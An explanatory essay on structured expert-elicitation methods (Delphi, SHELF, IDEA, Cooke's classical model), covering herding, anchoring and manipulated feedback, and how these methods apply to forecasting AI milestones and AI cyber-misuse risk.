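Nearly everyone on the automation panel thought that automation would cause very serious unemployment, but employment in the United States kept growing for decades. One respondent had objected that levels of technology and employment were unrelated, but this view appears only in a quotation in the appendix. Gordon and Helmer admit that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and let the panels criticise those reasons.

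### Why the answers moved closer together

Gordon and Helmer measured agreement by the width of the range containing the middle half of the answers. When they asked a question more than once, the final width was typically 63% of the first. If every panellist had moved 39% of the way to the median, the final width would have been 61% of the first. Ordinary deference to a displayed number could therefore explain all of the narrowing, even if nobody learned anything about the technology.

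The narrowing could have other explanations. Only 15% of the people on the automation panel answered all four questionnaires, and 42% answered just one. If a panelist answers "never" and then stops replying, the range narrows just as it would if she had been persuaded. Newcomers also saw the earlier panel's answers before giving their own, much like the newcomers in the dark-room experiment.

The medians also moved, which deference to the displayed median can't explain. The science panel forecast when drugs that change people's personalities would be in wide and accepted use. Its median was 2050 in the second questionnaire, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Before their last answer, panellists had read that the majority expected this by 2000, so deferring to that date should have kept their answers near it.

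Switching from fixed-years to fixed-probabilities questions, which produce earlier dates in ESPAI, may have caused part of the first jump. But when the format changed, the forecast for control over heredity moved later, from 1993 to 2000, so the format can't have been the only influence. Gordon and Helmer had also reworded both items. They suspected the new wording had helped narrow the ranges, but were less sure what had moved the medians.

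With two months between questionnaires, panellists could also react to the news. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the panel on war prevention estimated the chance of another major war within ten years. Nobody who answered both times raised their estimate, and the typical person cut it by a fifth. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to events in between, which included a treaty banning most nuclear tests. An improvement that comes from new evidence doesn't show that Delphi works, since the panellists could have used that evidence on their own.

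### Panels that saw an invented answer

An organiser can test how strongly the summary influences participants by falsifying it. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant did this in a Delphi about the goals of a school of education, which they reported in 1971. They included a bogus goal, which participants rated well below average. Cyphert and Gant then told the participants that it had received a high rating. In the next round, participants rated it well above average, though it didn't reach the top ten.

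One item in one study is weak evidence, and people may not have had firm views about the goals of a school. A larger test used US Air Force officers who were studying for business degrees. Two groups of thirty officers judged the same thirty factual statements. Each group received false statistics about a different fifteen, so its answers on those could be compared with the answers of the group that had not been deceived about them. The officers' answers largely ended up where the experimenter wanted them, and extra rounds made the manipulation more effective. The manipulation also worked in a similar test with questions of value.

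Each extra round should move a panel's median closer to a falsely reported one. If an organiser keeps telling the original five forecasters that their median is 20, and they keep giving that figure a weight of 0.39, their real median rises from 12 to 15.1, then 17.0, then 18.2. If the organiser reported the median honestly, it would stay at 12.

The officers also became less confident when they received false statistics, regardless of how sure they had been at first. The students in Zurich, who saw real answers, became more confident. Perhaps the officers noticed that their colleagues' supposed answers were odd but followed them anyway.

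Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from false group feedback. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people to estimate the areas of irregular shapes. They all knew more than enough mathematics to answer sensibly by themselves, but most still tended to move towards a false group answer.

These experiments measure deference well, but they exaggerate the danger to the median in an honest Delphi, where panellists see the group's real median rather than an invented one. The greater danger is that the range will be too narrow if panellists move their answers towards the summary, as happened in Zurich. The organiser can avoid much of this problem by reporting the spread of the first answers alongside the final median.

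### Agreement and accuracy

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports the same narrowing in RAND's own experiments, where a wide spread in the first round usually shrank with each later round. Early users often took this as a sign that Delphi worked.

Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND, attacked the method in a 1974 report that became the book *Delphi Critique*. He found that typical Delphi studies fell short of professional standards for questionnaires and experiments in the design of questions, the choice of respondents and the reliability of the answers. He also called the consensus spurious and likened it to the agreement people reach in dark-room experiments.

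The technology analyst Joseph Coates replied that Sackman had missed the point. He argued that Delphi is a way of reaching a considered judgement when there is no good theory or data, so the standards for psychological tests don't apply. Gordon and Helmer had earlier made a similar defence, arguing that vague questions and uncertain expertise are at least as harmful when planners rely on expert opinion less systematically. This is a fair defence of asking experts in an orderly way, but it doesn't justify showing them the median, which Sackman's comparison with the dark room calls into question.

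Rowe and Wright (1996) note that much of the criticism concerned the lack of evidence and the poor conduct of early studies. In a review published in 1999, the same researchers counted how Delphi had done in experiments:

| Compared with | Delphi more accurate | Less accurate | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of people who never interacted | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

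So Delphi usually helps in experiments, even compared with a simple average, but a count like this doesn't show how large the gains were. Many of the tests also had students answer general knowledge questions with only a few numbers as feedback, so they are a poor guide to how well a panel of specialists would forecast thirty years ahead.

Accuracy can improve even if honest feedback leaves the median unchanged. One explanation is that people who know less move further, which can bring the mean closer to the true value. Suppose the forecasters who said 8 and 12 are the best informed and keep their answers, while the other three move halfway to the median of 12. The mean falls from 12 to 11.6, closer to the true 10. If the two who said 16 and 20 keep their answers instead and the others move halfway, the mean rises to 13.2. The median is 12 in both cases. As with the exchanges of numbers described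 earlier, the organiser can't count on the better-informed members being the ones who keep their answers.

RAND also tested short-range predictions, with eight groups of about 20 people. Two rounds of Delphi worked at least as well for these as for facts from an almanac. The spread of a group's answers was also a better guide to its accuracy on predictions than on almanac questions. So disagreement contains information about error, which is another reason to record it before the rounds remove it.

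Longer-range forecasts have done worse. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how contributors to a 1969 Delphi later reviewed their own predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This is only one study, and eight years may be too short to judge some of the predictions, but the contributors had no obvious reason to judge themselves harshly.

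### Numbers, facts and reasons

The kind of feedback panellists receive between rounds matters more than the amount. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) had two groups answer 20 general knowledge questions and then revise their answers. Feeding back individual percentiles did no better than the median and quartiles. When the organisers added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, people changed more of their answers and became significantly more accurate.

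Rowe and Wright compared three versions of a forecasting exercise. Some people simply answered again, some saw statistics about the group's answers, and some read other people's reasons. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts less than the others, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. The others' larger changes did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

The exchange of reasons is probably the best argument for using the full Delphi procedure instead of a quick poll that shows the median. Panelists can examine a reason and reject it, but a median pulls them towards it whether or not it is right. If most of the panel shares an error, the median will reflect it, and only reasons and facts can correct it.

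Reasons can mislead as well. In 1964, the minority expected control over heredity to come after 2000 or never. They argued that doctors would have to treat an embryo and could not reach it in the womb. The argument sounded sensible and panellists had no way to check it at the time, but the early successes of gene therapy came from altering children's own cells after birth. A vivid reason can also seem more convincing than it should, as with ESPAI's question about losing control of AI.

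### Forecasting what one wants

Panellists' own hopes can still bias their forecasts even when anonymity removes other people's influence. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) found that experts in Delphi panels tended to give higher probabilities to developments they considered desirable, a tendency called desirability bias. If most of a panel wants the same thing, the median will include this bias, and each round will make the bias look more like a shared judgement.

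The 1964 study shows how easily wishes and forecasts mix. The science panel's first question asked for inventions the world urgently needed, so its list left out technologies nobody wanted. The automation panel rated ten ways to deal with unemployment, such as retraining and a shorter working week, on effectiveness, desirability and probability, and the three sets of ratings were very similar. Creating new kinds of jobs came near the top on all three, and laws to protect household jobs from automation came at the bottom. The ratings could match without bias, because governments are more likely to adopt measures that are popular and effective. But people rarely get everything they approve of, so a panel whose forecasts follow its preferences this closely should at least explain why.

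The panel on war prevention was even more hopeful. When its members imagined that governments vigorously pursued the measures they favoured, their median estimate of the chance of war within ten years fell by 75%, but the typical member's estimate fell by only 25%. Both figures can be right, because one person near the middle can move the median a lot. If five people estimate 2.5%, 3%, 10%, 10% and 12%, and then revise these to 2.5%, 2.25%, 2.5%, 7.5% and 9% respectively, the median falls from 10% to 2.5%, a drop of 75%, although three of the five lowered their estimates by a quarter. To show how far a panel has been persuaded, an organiser should therefore report the individual changes as well as the change in the median.

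Some panellists may also shade their answers on purpose. One of Gordon and Helmer's respondents objected that publishing a forecast could change the outcome, since a warning of war might prompt governments to prevent it. Gordon and Helmer replied that an honest forecast is still possible. If *f*(*x*) is the chance of an event after someone publishes a forecast of *x*, the forecaster needs a value for which:

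***f*(*x*) = *x***

For example, the chance of war might be 30% if nobody publishes a forecast, and fall by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the published forecast. A forecast of 20% would then be accurate, because it would lower the chance to 20%. A panellist who wants to frighten governments into acting will say 40%, which would lower the chance to 10% and make her forecast wrong. Anonymity makes this easier, because nobody can hold her accountable for the forecast afterwards.

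## How structured elicitation protects independent judgement

Showing a Delphi panel its own median draws the answers together whether or not the median is right. Other forms of expert elicitation (formal procedures for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts) also start from private answers but use them differently. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts discuss their answers and agree on one forecast. In the IDEA protocol, they discuss their answers and then revise them privately, and the organiser averages the revised answers. Cooke's classical model needs no discussion and gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues) lists these three and a modified Delphi among the five main protocols for healthcare decisions.

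### SHELF and the impartial observer

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the SHELF elicitation method at the University of Sheffield. According to the SHELF website, its documents should allow even an untrained facilitator to run a competent session. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. The facilitator trains the experts in probability with a practice problem. The experts then tell each other about their expertise, their evidence and any stake they have in the result. Each expert gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles for the quantity. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's figures, shows everyone the curves and asks about the differences. Finally, the group agrees on one curve, and the facilitator checks that the experts accept what it implies.

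Experts who disagree may never accept a single probability distribution as their own. In SHELF, they are therefore asked to judge what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion. Suppose one expert expects a milestone in about 5 years and another in about 20. They can keep their own views and agree only on how much weight the observer would give each argument, perhaps 60% to the first expert's and 40% to the second's.

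The private curves protect the experts' first judgements, but a number in the briefing material can still anchor everybody before they draw them. The first curve that anyone proposes for the observer can also anchor the group. Authority can influence the experts even more easily, because they describe their credentials before they judge anything and then argue face to face. A confident speaker who can't change a colleague's mind may still persuade her that the observer would be impressed. Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes the aim as a consensus that a guided group reaches by sharing information, so the protection depends heavily on the facilitator. Keeping the private curves on file at least lets a reader see which experts moved away from their first judgements.

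Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with Cooke's model and with equal weighting while planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three methods did better than the individual experts on questions with known answers, and SHELF did best. However, there were only three experts, and two had helped write the trial's grant application. SHELF let the experts pool what they knew, while the other two methods only combined their separate answers. SHELF's advantage may therefore come from the discussion rather than the imagined observer.

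### IDEA and the second private answer

The IDEA protocol is named for its four steps, "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people, chosen for variety rather than seniority. Each person researches the questions without talking to the other participants and answers privately. For a quantity, she gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then her best guess, then her confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the truth lies between the two bounds.

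People choose different confidence levels, so the organiser stretches or shrinks everyone's range to the same level, usually 80%:

**new lower bound = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80% / stated confidence**

**new upper bound = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80% / stated confidence**

Suppose an expert expects a technology in 8 years, gives a range of 4 to 16 years and is 60% confident in that range. Her new range is 2.7 to 18.7 years. She can change it in the second round if it doesn't match what she believes.

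The experts then see a graph of the individual answers under codenames, along with the group's average. A facilitator asks what could make the true value very high or very low and clears up differences in how they read the question. The experts don't have to agree. They answer again in private, and the organiser averages the second answers.

As in Delphi, anonymity limits a famous panellist's influence, though colleagues may recognise her arguments. Background data that organisers add to a question can act as an anchor, and Hemming and colleagues advise holding it back until after the first round. The average on the feedback graph is also an anchor, like the median in Delphi.

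One example shows how discussion can correct an extreme estimate. A group estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per short survey tow at a site on the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts said 0.50 or fewer, but the other answer was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. Taking the median of the original answers would have removed most of the error without any discussion.

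Averaging the experts' bounds causes another problem. If one expert gives a range of 2 to 4 years and another gives 18 to 20, the average range is 10 to 12 years, which neither of them believes. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge large studies in which this method did worse than averaging whole distributions, but they keep it because it is simple.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the full procedure on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as future water temperatures and turtle strandings. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds. Thirteen questions could be scored.

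| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Error score, median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error score, median group | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Groups' 80% ranges that contained the truth (median) | 69% | 77% |

Averaging reduced error more than discussion did, since a typical group's average was more accurate before discussion than a typical individual's guess was afterwards. When individuals changed a best guess, they improved it a median of 67% of the time, whereas changes in a group's average were improvements only 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. Pooling all 58 people's guesses was no more accurate than pooling those of a typical group of five to nine.

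The participants showed little sign of herding. They changed their best guesses on a median of only three questions, and the researchers think they were anchored on their own first answers. Writing down a private answer may therefore protect people from their colleagues' influence by making them less willing to change their minds, which is a drawback when the colleagues are right. The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the discussion.

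Status was a poor guide to accuracy here too. Self-rated expertise and years of experience were practically unrelated to accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate people.

### Does it help to ask for the bounds first?

IDEA asks for the lowest and highest values before the best guess. Hemming and colleagues argue that this order leads people to consider evidence for extreme outcomes and avoid anchoring on their best guess. SHELF also asks for the outer values first.

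The four questions come from Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. They ran three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts in public health and ecology. Ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but better than in earlier research. Letting experts state their own confidence seemed to work better than assigning them a level, although the size of the benefit was very uncertain (*d* = 0.61, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 1.18). That result supports the confidence question, but it doesn't show whether the order of the questions matters.

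In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested whether people estimate more accurately when they give their best guess before or after their bounds and confidence rating. The three experiments involved 550 people, half assigned to each order. All the answers were percentages, such as the share of a person's bones that are in the head. The average error was about 22 percentage points with the best guess first and 20 with it last. Accuracy was better with the bounds first in all nine comparisons, although only one of the nine differences was statistically significant. The pooled effect was small but distinguishable from zero (*d* = 0.285).

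The results fit the anchoring explanation less well. If people anchored on their own best guess, they should have given narrower ranges after stating it, but the ranges were about equally wide in both orders, and people were equally overconfident. People who gave their best guess last had spent longer on the question by then, which could explain the small gain in accuracy. The participants were members of the public answering online, so experts might respond differently.

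An organiser who needs upper and lower bounds anyway loses nothing by asking for them first. But forecasters may still anchor on a number in the question. If they have just read that a measure stands at 1.5 hours, they may place both bounds too close to that figure.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's model takes no account of experts' authority. Alongside the questions of interest, experts answer test questions (often called seed questions) whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, they usually give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These figures divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

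The calibration score measures how well the results match those shares. The organiser first calculates the misfit, adding up over the four sections:

**misfit = sum of [observed share × ln(observed share / expected share)]**

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much misfit by chance. With *n* questions, 2*n* × misfit approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives that probability.

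The information score rewards narrow ranges. It compares the expert's probabilities with a flat distribution over a background range wide enough for everyone's answers:

**information = sum of [probability of section × ln(probability of section / section's share of the background range)]**

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information. If the calibration score is below a cutoff, the weight is zero.

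Suppose two experts answer ten test questions, each with a background range of 0 to 100. Both always give 50 as their median, but the cautious expert gives 20 and 80 as the outer values while the bold expert gives 40 and 60.

| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four sections | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
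| Product | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 62% | 38% |

The bold expert is five times as informative as the cautious one, but her calibration score is an eighth as high, so she gets less weight. If the cautious expert gives an AI milestone a 20% chance by 2030 and the bold expert gives it 60%, the weighted forecast is 35%, compared with 40% under equal weights.

If one of the ten true values had been 39 instead of 41, the cautious expert's scores would stay the same, but the bold expert's calibration score would fall to 0.014. With a cutoff of 0.05, she would lose all her weight and the group's forecast would drop to 20%. Williams and colleagues cite a recommendation to use more than ten test questions, and Bolger and Rowe's calculation that it takes 1,546 judgements to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration.

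*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. But the researchers scored both methods with the same formula and test questions that they had used to set Cooke's weights, which favoured those weights.

A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the questions and score the forecast on the rest. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* reports that performance weights still produced more accurate, better calibrated and more informative combined judgements in such cross-validation studies. However, Williams and colleagues cite one comparison in which Cooke's weights produced narrower but less well calibrated distributions than equal weights, and another in which the two did about equally well. The favourable results also concern quantities, such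 as a temperature or a cost. They don't show that the weights improve probabilities of single events, which people often ask for when forecasting AI.

Cooke's model does not correct for an anchor that affects only the question of interest. If every expert has read the same famous date for human-level AI, but no such number exists for the test questions, the experts can score very well on the test and still all be biased towards that date. The organiser's choice of test questions also determines whose opinions count.

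### What carries over to AI

Good test questions about AI are scarce. A test question should resemble the question of interest and preferably concern a future event, because experts may remember the outcomes of past ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Organisers who base test questions on benchmarks may therefore need new benchmarks for their next panel.

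Benchmark results also tend to rise together, so ten of them may carry no more information than two independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for related test questions, but a correction cannot replace the missing evidence. Since a good record on benchmarks is also weak evidence of skill at long-range forecasting, equal weights are safer for now. An organiser who still wants to use past scores should shrink them heavily towards the average.

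Asking panel members for their first answers in private protects independent judgement less when the topic is AI than when it is obscure, because the members already know which dates the others have publicly predicted.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to use these procedures for AI risk. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour IDEA workshop on cyberattacks. Participants estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with the help of an AI model, given the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve. They all saw a baseline of 25% for criminals without AI. The exercises came in order of difficulty, and some participants said this had inclined them to raise each successive estimate.

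The experts worked in two groups, and the published answers for the fourth exercise show what discussion did:

| | First answers | Second answers | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that found the exercises impressive | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 52% to 58% |
| Group that found them unlike real attacks | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% | 33.5% to 33% |

Publishing both rounds revealed that agreement grew within each group while the gap between the groups widened from 18 points to 25. A single group would probably have reported one of these views, or something in between, with a misleadingly narrow range. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and they had only five minutes to discuss each exercise.

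The 25% baseline probably influenced the answers. For the easiest exercise, all seven second answers were between 25.5% and 30%, though they might well have been close to 25% without it, since an easy exercise suggests little extra danger. As with LEAP's 1.5-hour baseline, leaving the figure out could have made the answers worse.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used IDEA again, with a longer schedule, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, although the question was how much AI would help attackers. So stating a baseline doesn't guarantee that people will use it. The workload was a larger obstacle. One model of a ransomware attack had ten components and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates in each round. Of the 43 experts the researchers approached,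 nine took part.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the procedure behind that study. It uses the median to summarise the first round and asks for a written reason with every estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi with a much larger panel of 272 experts, 79% of whom completed every round. Nobody can yet score these forecasts against outcomes, so the studies show that the procedures are workable, but not whether the forecasts are accurate.

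Some researchers hope to replace scarce experts with language models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, reports that few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk, and suggests putting simulated experts through a structured process too. One advantage of models is that they can answer plenty of test questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of models and found that they helped most when some models were unreliable. When all the models were strong, simple averaging was competitive. In the ransomware study, simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of humans but estimated quantities, such as the number of attackers, up to 70% lower. They also disagreed less with each other, perhaps because the five personas ran on one model and so were not independent.

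### A protocol for one AI question

Suppose an organiser wants to know when METR will first report that a publicly available model has an 80% time horizon of one working month (167 hours). Participants in the malware workshop asked whether a model had to solve a task once or consistently, and in how many attempts. The organiser should settle such points in advance and decide what happens if METR stops publishing the measure.

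She recruits 40 people and randomly assigns half to the fixed-years format and half to the fixed-probabilities format. People in the fixed-probabilities group give their 10% and 90% dates before their 50% date, and they may answer "never". Within each format, a random half sees METR's latest measurement and the other half sees no number. Everyone answers privately, gives reasons, and lists any published forecasts they remember. Those who weren't shown the measurement also say whether they looked it up, because doing so would weaken the comparison.

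The organiser checks the answers for mistakes, then divides the panel into four discussion groups that don't communicate with each other. Each group first receives its members' reasons, without names or forecast dates, together with the METR measurement. Members privately record an interim answer. They see the individual forecasts only after this, with no median or mean. After a discussion, they revise their answers privately. The interim answers show how far the reasons and the measurement changed people's forecasts before they saw any colleague's number.

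| Step | Evidence for it | Tested on AI forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Two random formats | The formats gave dates 17 years apart for HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI | Yes, in surveys without discussion |
| No baseline for half the panel | Plausible numbers on the answer's scale pull estimates strongly | Apparently not |
| Private first answers | Estimize's consensus improved when users forecast independently | Used by Murray and colleagues, but not compared with an alternative |
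| Reasons before numbers | Readers of reasons in Rowe and Wright's experiment made fewer but better changes | Apparently not in this order |
| Private revision | Small gains in the reef study by Hemming and colleagues, without a control group | Used, but not scored |
| Both rounds published | Exchange narrowed the range in Zurich without a significant gain in accuracy | Done in the malware workshop |

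Asking people which forecasts they remember is also untested. They may not know what influenced them; few of the estate agents in Tucson named the listing price as an influence. A list of the forecasts people remember would still let the organiser check whether those who remember the same one give similar dates.

For the final forecast, she fits a curve to each person's answers, takes the median probability for each year within each format, and averages the two formats equally. She gives no one extra weight. She could add a dozen short-range questions to start building a record for later panels.

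Forty people are enough to produce a forecast but barely enough to measure the effect of the format. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 20 has a standard error of 9.5 points, so only a gap of about 19 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. With 200 people split in half, a gap of about 8 points would be enough. The same limits apply to the baseline, so failing to find an effect of the format or the baseline in a small panel does not show that there is none.

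The organiser then publishes every answer from the first, interim and final stages, under codenames and sorted by format and baseline. Suppose the middle half of the first answers runs from 2028 to 2036, and the middle half of the final answers from 2029 to 2032. If the range narrowed when people read the reasons and the METR measurement, the narrower range may be justified. If it narrowed only after they saw each other's dates, a reader should plan for the wider range.
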